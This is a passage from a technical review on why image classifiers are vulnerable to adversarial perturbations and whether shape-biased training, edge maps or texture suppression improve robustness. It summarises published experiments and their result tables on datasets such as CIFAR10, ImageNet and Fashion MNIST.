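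## Why might reliance on local features make a network easy to fool?

Networks trained only on photographs recognise objects largely by small features and make little use of broken contours. This could explain adversarial fragility only if small features are easier to disturb than large ones. This is simplest to check in a classifier that only adds up weighted pixels, because the damage an attack can do to it is easy to calculate.

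### The worst shift in a linear score

Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and answers "panda" if the total is positive and "gibbon" if it is negative. An attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, each by the full ε:

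$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i w_i \delta_i = -\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If each input value can change by at most ε, the largest possible shift in a linear score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The fast gradient sign method produces this shift because the gradient of a linear score is its weights. This calculation underlies Goodfellow and colleagues' view that fragility comes from many tiny changes adding up.

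Suppose a picture contains two cues for "panda", a faint texture that covers much of it and a strong contour that covers very little. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this case. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and contrast is how far each pixel departs from the average in the direction that favours "panda". ε is 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

| | Faint texture | Strong contour |
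|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 10,000 | 100 |
| Absolute weight of each pixel | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Signal (pixels × weight × contrast) | 2 | 5 |
| Worst shift (ε × pixels × weight) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of the signal lost | 50% | 2% |

With a budget of 8/255, common in tests on CIFAR10, the texture score could shift by up to about 3.1, enough to turn evidence for "panda" into evidence for "gibbon". The contour would still contribute 4.7 of its original 5.

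It is tempting to blame the texture's size, since it gives the attacker a hundred times as many pixels to work with. Borji reasons along these lines when he links the large number of texture pixels to networks' susceptibility to attack. But for a cue with n pixels, weight w and contrast c,

$$\frac{\text{worst shift}}{\text{signal}} = \frac{\epsilon\, n\, w}{n\, w\, c} = \frac{\epsilon}{c}$$

The fraction of the signal lost depends only on the contrast, because the number of pixels and the weight cancel. A zebra's stripes, with a contrast of 0.5, would lose 2% of their signal no matter how much of the picture they filled. The outline of a white dog against snow, with a contrast of 0.02, would lose half.

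If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, a large area makes a cue harder to cancel. Canceling a cue completely takes a perturbation of length c√n, which is 2 for the texture and 5 for the contour. The texture would be safer if it covered more pixels at the same contrast.

Size does help explain why a network would rely on such a faint cue. If ordinary photographs add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel, a single pixel of the texture is almost useless, because its signal is only a fifth of the noise. Over 10,000 pixels, the noise mostly cancels and the signal is 20 times as large as what remains. The texture is thus a reliable cue on ordinary photographs, and random changes of plus or minus 0.01 to each pixel would typically move its score by only 0.01, a hundredth of the worst shift.

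The hypothesis therefore needs the extra premise that the local cues networks use are faint. Some local cues have high contrast, such as the small dark patch around a panda's eye. A network that relied on that patch would be using local shape but would not be fragile for this reason.

Some evidence suggests that bold cues are safer. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) compared networks trained on handwritten digits with networks trained on CIFAR10 photographs. They measured how quickly accuracy fell as the allowed perturbation grew, relative to each network's accuracy without an attack. The digit networks lost accuracy more slowly in all three architectures, including one in which every hidden unit received the whole image and so had no small receptive field.

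The researchers then averaged each digit with a photograph and trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. The networks that named digits were generally more robust, although both groups learned from the same kind of picture. This fits the linear calculation, since digits consist of bold strokes. However, naming digits is also easier, and the researchers used only the fast gradient sign method to attack the networks, a weak test that can miss gradient masking.

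### Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse

The linear example takes for granted that a network would put weight on faint cues when bolder ones are available. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary training leads to exactly this. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

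$$\mathbb{E}[y\, f(x)] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but does not meet the second for any γ. In the linear example, the faint texture would be robustly useful at a perturbation budget of 0.01 and non-robust at 8/255. Ordinary training rewards only the correlation on the left.

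Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple model that shows why faint features can get more weight than bold ones. The two classes follow normal distributions with opposite averages. If the features vary independently, the most accurate classifier gives each feature a weight equal to its average divided by its variance. If a texture feature has an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and an outline feature has 0.5 for both, the two are equally reliable, but their weights are 50 and 2. Each feature contributes 1 to the average score, for a total of 2. Changing both features by 0.04 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 2.08, almost entirely through the texture, and reverses the answer.

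To find out whether real networks use such features, the researchers built a training set in which only the perturbations pointed to the right answer:

1. Take a photograph, such as one of a dog, and pick a target class, such as "bird".
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the dog as a bird.
3. Save the perturbed photograph with the label "bird". To a person, it is a mislabelled picture of a dog.
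4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

One version used random targets, and another used a fixed rule that, for example, gave every dog the target "bird". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader categories.

| Training set | CIFAR10 | Restricted ImageNet |
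|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned from the visible content would call every dog a bird and get almost everything wrong, while guessing would get 10% right on CIFAR10. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) reports that the CIFAR10 perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, which is less than 0.01 per colour value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image.

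Ilyas and colleagues also made training images that matched the originals only in the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network had substantial robust accuracy, even though its own training included no attacks. When they used the features of an ordinary network instead, the new network had almost no robust accuracy. This is good evidence that fragility depends partly on which features the training images contain.

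None of this shows that the non-robust features are local. Their definition refers to a perturbation budget, not to size or shape, so a faint outline could qualify and a bold patch of fur might not. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss these features because they are fine patterns spread throughout the image. Borji goes further and lists edges, corners and shape as robust features and texture as a non-robust one, but the relabelling experiment did not test this division. Training a BagNet on the relabelled images would test more directly whether the features are local, since a BagNet can learn only features that fit within a small patch.

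### How well the relabelling result has held up

Three months after the paper appeared, the online journal *Distill* published several replies, which Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) introduce in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Two of them offered other explanations for what the new networks had learned. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features of the target class. He estimated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy with random targets, a sizeable share that still leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. The objection is also weaker for the fixed-rule version, where the robust features visible in each picture strongly indicate the wrong answer.

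In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. He treats the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from errors. If he is right, that experiment is weaker evidence that the perturbations themselves contain useful features, because wrong labels can pass on information without perturbation.

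Nakkiran showed that many attacks do not use shared features at all. He looked for perturbations that would fool one ResNet-18, f, while ten others with the same training, fᵢ, kept giving the correct label y. His attack minimises

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these perturbations. The results below are for CIFAR10 with a budget of 8/255 per pixel:

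| | Fools the intended network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled the network they were made for, but they fooled hardly any others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. In a response printed with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that his result strengthens the link between such features and attacks that carry over to other networks. Both points seem fair, but the result also means that removing every non-robust feature from the training images might not make a network robust.

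The accuracy in the first row depends heavily on the budget and the norm. With ordinary PGD, the predictions of Nakkiran's new network matched the visible content on 40.4% of test images and the perturbation on 23.7%. With a Euclidean budget of 2.5, they matched the visible content on 27.3% and the perturbation on 33.2%. Useful non-robust features exist, but they do not always outweigh the robust ones.

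Nakkiran's other experiment is a more serious problem for the idea that faint cues make networks easy to fool. He made images that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. After one pass through them, the network was robust. Once it had fitted 99.9% of them, including the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

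This cue is as strong as a cue can be and fills the whole picture, but the network still became fragile because it had to bend its decision boundary sharply to fit the wrong labels. In a nonlinear network, changing each pixel by at most a small amount ε can shift the score by up to roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, and training can make the gradient steep even when the cue is strong. Depending on a faint cue therefore makes a network fragile, and a strong cue prevents this only if the network also responds to it smoothly.

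### Attacks on edge detectors

Edges survive an attack on a classifier almost intact, at least according to a standard edge-detection program. Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, tested what happens when the attack targets the edge detector itself. They used HED, a convolutional network built from VGG16 that estimates the probability of an edge at every pixel. They scored it against human-drawn boundaries on 200 photographs, using the F-score, which is 1 for a perfect match. Their strongest attack tried to remove real edges and create false ones:

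| Largest change to any pixel (out of 255) | F-score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.637 |
| 4 | 0.445 |
| 8 | 0.332 |
| 16 | 0.312 |

Recognising objects by their outlines would therefore not be enough to protect a network. The attacks created false edges more easily than they removed real ones. They usually failed to remove high-contrast edges, such as the outline of an animal's leg, but succeeded on edges that need more context to detect, such as the boundary between a mountain and the sky. HED produces edge maps at five depths, and the four deeper maps, which have larger receptive fields, were easier to attack than the shallowest.

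One would expect the opposite if local processing caused the fragility. Other factors could explain the result, though, since edges that need context may also be faint, and attacks on deeper layers can exploit more of the network's weights. HED also does not have to join separate fragments, so the experiment tests edge detection more than contour integration.

The same perturbations also reduced the accuracy of classifiers that weren't used to compute them. An attack designed to create false edges cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.6% to 37.2%. When Cosgrove and Yuille shuffled the perturbation's pixels, accuracy was 71.4%, so the damage came from the perturbation's structure. A direct attack on VGG16 with the same settings also left ResNet-50 at 71.4%. These networks therefore seem to share a dependence on edge signals, which is further evidence that they use more than surface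 texture.

Cosgrove and Yuille also tried the edge attacks on a ResNet-50 trained partly on repainted photographs, which encourage the use of shape. This network did better than an ordinary ResNet-50 against an attack that created edges (48.8% versus 35.0%) but worse against one that raised HED's error (41.0% versus 46.2%). Relying more on shape seems to have changed which perturbations worked best.

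### When small receptive fields help

Local processing can even help against an adversarial patch. In this attack, the attacker can freely change the pixels in one small area of the image but cannot change the rest.

Suppose that a network divides the image into overlapping squares, classifies each one separately and takes a vote, much as a BagNet adds up evidence from small patches. Each square is r pixels wide, and neighbouring squares start s pixels apart. A patch p pixels wide overlaps any square that starts up to r − 1 pixels before it or anywhere along its width, so there are p + r − 1 possible starting points. Only one starting point in every s has a square, so the number of squares affected along each side is about

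$$\frac{p + r - 1}{s}$$

A patch 32 pixels wide can overlap (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 squares per side, or 36 in all, if the squares are 17 pixels wide and spaced 8 pixels apart. An image 224 pixels wide has 26 such squares per side, or 676 in all, so the patch can affect only about 5% of the votes. With squares 33 pixels wide, it could affect 64 out of 576, or 11%. If every unit received the whole image, the patch could affect every vote.

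Certified defences use this limit to prove that no patch of a given size can change the answer. If each square casts one vote and a patch can change 36 of them, it can move at most 36 votes from the leading class to a rival. That narrows the lead by up to 72, so the answer is safe if the lead is greater than 72. The proof requires a cap on each square's vote, because a patch could otherwise give a few squares scores large enough to outweigh the rest.

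This protection does not extend to the attacks in the rest of the literature, which spread a small change over the whole image and can reach all 676 votes at once. Small receptive fields limit how far the effect of a large local change can spread, but they do not make the features inside each square harder to alter. Whether local processing makes a network easy to fool therefore depends on which changes the attacker can make to the image.

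### High-dimensional geometry

Some researchers explain adversarial fragility by the number of dimensions in an image, without reference to shape or texture. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. In a space with that many dimensions, almost every image can be close to one that the network misclassifies, even if such images are rare.

Suppose that images followed a standard normal distribution and that a classifier got a fraction μ of them wrong. A theorem known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of all images would lie within a distance

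$$d = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu)$$

of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. For an error rate of 1%, d is 2.33, regardless of the number of dimensions. A typical image would have a length of √150,528 ≈ 388, so changing it by 0.6% of its length would often be enough to reach an error. Better accuracy would not help much, because cutting errors tenfold to 0.1% would only raise the distance to 3.09.

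The theorem does not directly apply to real photographs because they do not follow a normal distribution. Neighbouring pixels are similar, and most random combinations of pixels look like static. The argument also leaves out how the classifier works, which makes it hard to explain why adversarial training helps as much as it does. Ilyas and colleagues object that such theories often fail to capture what happens in practice, and their experiments give one example. If adversarial perturbations led only to arbitrary pockets of error, a network trained on them should not learn to classify ordinary photographs.

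### Interference between features in superposition

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's internal signals represent, and it suggests another cause. A layer with a few hundred units may represent thousands of features by giving each one a direction that overlaps slightly with others. This arrangement is known as superposition, and it works because only a few features are active in any one photograph. If feature i has activity aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length one, reading feature j from the layer's activity h gives

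$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. An attacker who activates each of them by just 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the reading of feature j, although nothing in the image supports it. The calculation is the same as in the linear case, with overlaps in place of pixel weights.

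Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had 20 units to represent 100 features. They controlled how many features the networks stored by changing how often the features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

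Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet-18, is less direct, because nobody can yet control superposition in such a network or measure it exactly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, and found that the autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition. It could also mean that the activity of these networks varies along fewer directions and is therefore easier to rebuild.

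Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted attacks on a small network that had to choose between 30 classes using 10 dimensions. The perturbations they calculated from the overlaps between features had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with those found by PGD, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, none of their 1,000 attempts at each perturbation budget they tested changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer.

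The researchers then put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and checked whether overlaps between the ten CIFAR10 classes predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten.

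The narrowest layer was an extreme case, and it also cut accuracy on ordinary images from 89.3% to 58.7%. In a network with room for every class, overlap between the final class directions seems to explain little about the attack. Interference in earlier layers might explain more, but the main experiments did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability, and they expect other causes to matter more in some networks.

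### What each explanation predicts about contour grouping

These explanations have different implications for a network that becomes better at joining fragments:

| Source of fragility | Expected effect of better contour grouping |
|---|---|
| Faint local cues | Higher robust accuracy, if bold contours replace the faint cues |
| Useful non-robust features | Little change if the network keeps using those features alongside contours |
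| High-dimensional geometry | No change beyond what a lower error rate would bring |
| Interference in superposition | Lower robust accuracy if grouping adds features to an already crowded layer, or higher if a few contour features replace many local ones |

Replacing texture with contours could protect a network much more than adding contours to texture. In the original linear example, an attacker needs a budget of 0.02 to cancel the texture alone and 0.5 to cancel the contour alone. If the network uses both, the signals add up to 7 and the absolute weights to 110, so a budget of 7/110 ≈ 0.064 is enough. Compared with using texture alone, adding the contour makes the network about three times as hard to fool, while replacing the texture with the contour would make it 25 times as hard.

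A network that learned to group contours very well but still relied on texture might gain only a little robustness, because an attacker could still exploit the texture. A small gain in a grouping experiment could therefore mean either that contours do not help or that the network still relies on texture.

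## Does training a network to use shape protect it from adversarial attack?

On photographs, training a network to use shape gives it little protection by itself. Silencing units that respond to texture raised robust accuracy noticeably against perturbations of up to 4/255, but by less than three points at 8/255. Repainting the training images made almost no difference at 10/255. Giving the network a map of edges worked much better, but the best-tested result comes from simple pictures of clothing.

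These methods test whether relying on local texture makes a network fragile. None of them trains a network to join separate fragments, so they provide no direct evidence about contour integration.

### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues made a training set called Stylized-ImageNet by repainting ImageNet photographs with the surface patterns of paintings. A patch of fur no longer predicts "dog" in these pictures, so a network trained on them has to rely more on shape.

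Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, attacked ResNet-50s with different mixtures of ordinary and repainted training images. They used universal perturbations, in which the attacker adds the same pattern to every image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

The search resembles PGD, but it takes each step on a batch of images instead of a single one. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a budget of 10/255:

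| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 7.5% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 7.7% |
| Both | 74.6% | 8.3% |

An attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each image can also use the universal pattern, so the best tailored attack is at least as strong as the universal one. Robust accuracy for the network trained only on repainted images therefore cannot exceed 7.7% at this budget. The network might still have an advantage at smaller budgets.

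Patterns computed for the other ImageNet networks did less damage to this network than patterns computed for the network itself. Co and colleagues conclude that repainting changes which features an attacker can exploit but doesn't make the network harder to attack. After a network trained on both kinds of image was trained further on ordinary photographs, it responded to attacks almost exactly like one that had never been trained on repainted images.

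Averaging the outputs of the three networks in the table raised the worst-case accuracy to 20.4%, with almost no loss on clean images. But the researchers had computed the patterns against individual networks, so an attacker who targeted the average directly would probably do more damage.

Repainting does help with common corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to shape bias, but repainting both makes texture useless as a cue and exposes the network to a much greater variety of surfaces. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects by training networks on different combinations of photographs, edge maps and repainted images. Robustness to corruptions depended on the repainting and did not clearly correlate with shape bias. They concluded that the variety of styles produced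 the robustness and that the increase in shape bias was a by-product.

The same confound affects experiments on attacks. If a network trained to use shape has higher robust accuracy, the cause could be its use of shape or something else that the training changed. One useful control is a network whose training has the same side effects but does not favour shape. Another is a network that acquires the same shape bias in a different way.

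### Silencing texture inside the network

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, changed the network's training instead of its images. Ordinary dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. Informative Dropout mostly silences units whose input looks like its surroundings, because a texture repeats itself and a corner usually does not. For a patch p and the patches p′ around it, the method estimates the information I in the patch and sets the chance r of silencing the unit:

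$$I(p) = -\log \sum_{p'} e^{-\|p - p'\|^2 / 2h^2} + \text{constant}, \qquad r \propto e^{-I(p)/T}$$

h sets how alike two patches must be to count as similar, and T controls how strongly the method distinguishes between patches. Suppose the neighbourhood contains 25 patches, including p itself. In a perfectly regular texture all 25 match p, so the sum is 25. If p lies on a straight edge, five patches might match, and if it lies on a corner, only p itself might match. With T = 1, each random draw is then 25 times as likely to silence the texture unit as the corner unit, and five times as likely to silence the edge unit as the corner unit. As T grows, these differences disappear and the method becomes ordinary dropout.

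After this training, the researchers removed the dropout and fine-tuned the network on clean images. When they cut test images into a four-by-four grid and shuffled the tiles, the network kept 79.9% of its accuracy, compared with 93.0% for an ordinary network. The trained network therefore depended more on the arrangement of the tiles. But the formula favours anything locally distinctive. Shi and colleagues note that it highlights a cat's stripes as well as its edges, so some of what the network learned may be bold local features.

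The researchers then attacked the networks with PGD on CIFAR10:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.57% | 55.26% | 7.99% | 0.01% |
| Informative Dropout | 94.08% | 59.35% | 12.41% | 0.03% |

The gain of about four points at the smaller budgets helps a defender very little. Accuracy falls so steeply between 1/255 and 2/255 that an attacker could cancel the advantage at 1/255 with a budget only about 9% larger. Gradient masking does not seem to be a serious problem here, since the attack still succeeds almost every time at 8/255. But the table gives only one figure per method, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gain.

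It is also unclear whether the gain comes from shape or from dropout in general. Shi and colleagues compared guided and random dropout on a different task, learning new categories from single examples. Accuracy was 35.2% with no dropout, 35.5% with random dropout and 37.9% with the best guided version. Attacking the same three networks would provide the control that Mummadi and colleagues' work suggests is needed.

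Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Defective Convolutional Networks*, silenced units permanently. Before training, they picked units in the early layers at random and fixed their outputs at zero:

$$z = M \odot f(w * x + b)$$

M is a grid of zeros and ones that stays the same during training and testing, and f is the layer's usual activation function. The next layer receives surface detail with many gaps. The researchers reasoned that these gaps would spoil texture but leave enough active units to carry shape information.

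Their tests support the first half of this reasoning and, more weakly, the second. On ImageNet photographs cut into 16 tiles and shuffled, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 84.4% and a defective one scored 56.9%. The defective network did only slightly better than the ordinary one on repainted versions of the photographs, scoring 20.2% compared with 15.3%.

The next table compares an ordinary ResNet-18 with one that kept 30% of its early units, both trained on CIFAR10. The transfer attack computes the perturbation on a different network, DenseNet-121, while the white-box attacks use the target's own gradients. The attack rows give the percentage of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly after the attack.

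| | Ordinary | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.33% | 91.83% |
| Transfer attack, 16/255 | 14.14% | 86.99% |
| White-box PGD, 2/255 | 23.80% | 49.01% |
| White-box PGD, 4/255 | 3.16% | 18.93% |
| White-box PGD, 8/255 | 0.02% | 2.86% |

The network that did well against the transfer attack fails almost completely under a white-box attack with half the budget. When Luo and colleagues computed the transfer attack on another defective network instead of DenseNet-121, only 36.8% of images were still classified correctly. The high score therefore depended partly on the attacker using a different kind of network from the target. This fits the finding of Co and colleagues, since perturbations tend to carry over between networks that have learned similar features.

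The white-box gain at 2/255 is the largest of its kind among these methods. It may be somewhat overstated, because the attack took only four steps and a longer one might find more damaging perturbations. A second experiment suggests that the gain is not due only to gradient masking. Luo and colleagues ran the Boundary attack, which uses the network's answers but no gradients, against a defective network that kept 10% of its early units. With colour values from 0 to 1, the typical perturbation had a Euclidean length of about 0.33, compared with 0.15 for the ordinary network. The defective network was harder to fool, but small perturbations still worked.

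Luo and colleagues respond to the white-box failures by arguing that some of the attacked images have changed their meaning. At budgets of 16/255 and above, attacks on defective networks sometimes produced recognisable parts of the wrong object, such as a frog's mouth. They showed each of 13 people 50 pairs of attacked images and asked which image better fitted the wrong label. On average, people chose the defective network's image 14 more times than the ordinary network's.

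That is reasonable evidence that the two networks use different features. The failures at 8/255 still count as failures, because people were judging which of two images better matched a wrong label, and the better match can still plainly show the original object.

### Classifying from edges

A more drastic way to remove texture is to give the classifier only edges. In *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) ran each image through an edge detector and trained a network on the output. They compared RCF, a neural network that finds edges, with Canny, a much older program that measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and applies thresholds.

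Canny's thresholds are a well-known cause of gradient masking. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the edge map unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it to search for an attack. Sun and colleagues therefore used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real edge detector to compute the classifier's input but takes its gradients from a smooth approximation of the detector.

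They also built a modified detector, Robust Canny, which sets weak brightness changes to zero early in the process. The results are for Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with a budget of 25/255:

| Accuracy with edges from | RCF | Canny | Robust Canny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.15% | 88.32% | 87.00% |
| One-step attack | 50.07% | 66.98% | 79.03% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 3.37% | 54.07% | 78.53% |
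| PGD, 40 steps | 0.18% | 39.99% | 76.75% |

RCF's classifier also received only edges, and the attack defeated it completely. Edges are therefore not enough to protect a classifier, as Cosgrove and Yuille's attacks on another neural edge detector would suggest. The protection came from how Robust Canny processed the edges.

A simplified detector shows what the early threshold does. Suppose it subtracts the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour and marks an edge if the difference exceeds τ. An attacker can move both pixels by ε, so the difference can change by 2ε. If τ is at least 2ε, the attacker cannot create an edge on a flat surface. But a real edge with a difference of c is safe only if

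$$c - 2\epsilon > \tau \ge 2\epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad c > 4\epsilon$$

For a budget of 25/255, c has to exceed 100/255, or 39% of the full brightness range. For 8/255, it has to exceed about 13%. Clothes photographed against a black background often have outlines this strong, but many objects in ordinary scenes have fainter edges, which the detector would have to discard or leave open to attack.

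Sun and colleagues found that how much clean accuracy fell depended on the data. In a second version of their method, a generative network added colour and texture back to the edges before classification. This recovered some clean accuracy on datasets with clear edges, but hardly any on datasets with complicated edges.

The Fashion MNIST result is still the best evidence that removing texture can protect a classifier without adversarial training. The attack was designed for the defence, and increasing it from 10 to 40 steps lowered Robust Canny's accuracy by less than two points. The result does not show that the classifier learned to use global shape, since an edge map also contains collars, buttons and other local details. Canny has one step that resembles grouping, which keeps weak edge pixels if they connect to strong ones. But the pixels have to touch, so this step cannot bridge a gap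 between fragments.

Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, added each photograph's edge map as a fourth channel after red, green and blue. After ordinary training on CIFAR10, the network scored 86.0% on clean images. PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 8/255 reduced this to 1.9%, almost the same as the 1.8% for a network that received only the photograph. When Borji recomputed the edge map from the attacked photograph before classifying it, accuracy rose to 30.6%.

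This gain is hard to interpret because the attack was designed for a different system. The attacker altered the edge map's pixels directly, but the defence then discarded that map and computed a new one from the photograph. The attacker did not account for how changes to the photograph would affect the new edges.

Borji tried to address this with two adaptive attacks on a classifier that received only edges. He attacked systems in which a neural network replaced Canny, then passed the resulting images to the real Canny and its classifier, which remained largely accurate. These were transfer attacks because, unlike BPDA, they did not use the real detector's output during the search. He expected the network that received both photographs and edges to be even harder to attack adaptively, but he inferred this from its better scores on the earlier tests.

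### Newer defences and tests

The main results for some later methods of suppressing texture are on difficult images other than adversarial ones. Tripathi (2023), in *Edges to Shapes to Concepts*, describes earlier work that put the texture of one object onto another and taught the network to label the shape and texture separately. Tripathi argues that this discourages the use of texture without directly rewarding the use of shape, and proposes training with edges instead.

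The reported improvements are on ImageNet-A (naturally difficult photographs), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions), ImageNet-C (corrupted images) and ImageNet-Sketch (sketches). The paper calls the ImageNet-A photographs "natural adversarial examples", which is confusing because nobody computed perturbations for them. A network could improve on all four benchmarks without becoming any more robust to PGD attacks.

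*ShapePuri* (2026) is a purification defence, which tries to counteract an adversarial perturbation instead of relying on the classifier to withstand it. It adds information about shape through signed distance functions, which record how far each point is from a boundary and on which side. The paper reports 84.06% accuracy on clean images and 81.64% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

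A loss of only 2.4 points would be remarkable, but the result needs independent testing with attacks designed for the complete system. Borji notes that other researchers had already broken earlier defences that used generative networks to clean up images. Even if the result holds, crediting it to shape would require a comparison with the same defence without the distance information.

Another recent experiment reverses the usual attack. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, visible changes that left a network's correct answer intact while making the object hard for people to recognise. For a minimum distance ε_l, the altered image x′ has to satisfy

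$$D(x, x') > \epsilon_l \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') = y$$

On CIFAR10, a ResNet-18 still classified all the altered images correctly with near-total confidence at a Euclidean distance of 16, about as large as the image content. In a pilot study, five people classified clean images with 85% accuracy and images altered by this distance with 8% accuracy.

The changes destroyed texture much faster than edges. At a distance of 5, a measure of texture similarity had fallen to zero, but the edge maps still matched the originals with an F1 score of 0.45. Borji reasoned that a network with a stronger preference for shape should make better use of the surviving edges, and tested this with a small vision transformer. But at every distance of 2.5 or more, the transformer retained 8 to 11 percentage points less of its clean accuracy than a second convolutional network, VGG-11, so it did not close the gap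 between networks and people.

The test has two weaknesses. The claim that transformers are biased towards shape comes from earlier research, and a small transformer trained only on CIFAR10 may not have this bias. VGG-11 may also have had an advantage, because Borji computed the images to suit another convolutional network, and the two networks may use similar features that people cannot see.

The result is also weak evidence about ordinary attacks. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy was as easy to exploit in this way as an undefended one. Across the defences Borji tested on CIFAR10, robust accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.02) with resistance to these larger changes.

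### Adding shape to adversarial training

Three of these papers also combined their methods with adversarial training. The table shows what each method added on CIFAR10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. "Free" adversarial training is a faster procedure that updates the perturbation and the weights together.

| Shape method | Adversarial training alone | With the shape method |
|---|---|---|
| Informative Dropout | 42.1% | 43.2% |
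| Defective network | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Recomputed edge map, "free" training | 44.9% | 45.2% |
| Recomputed edge map, PGD training | 45.0% | 66.1% |

The last row stands out, but the attack again did not account for the edge detector. When the same network was given the altered edge map, its accuracy was 15.5%, far below that of the network trained without edges. Borji suggests that the edge map works like a checksum, because adversarial training teaches the network to rely on freshly computed edges when the other channels are misleading. If so, an attacker who targeted those edges by altering the photograph could reduce the 66.1% considerably.

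Borji's results with "free" training are averages of three runs, which varied by less than a point, so the 0.3-point difference may well be chance. He also tried "fast" adversarial training, which uses a one-step attack. The average was 38.1% without edges (runs ranged from 20.5% to 56.9%) and 41.6% with recomputed edges (26.5% to 65.6%). With that much variation, the 3.5-point difference isn't evidence that the edges help.

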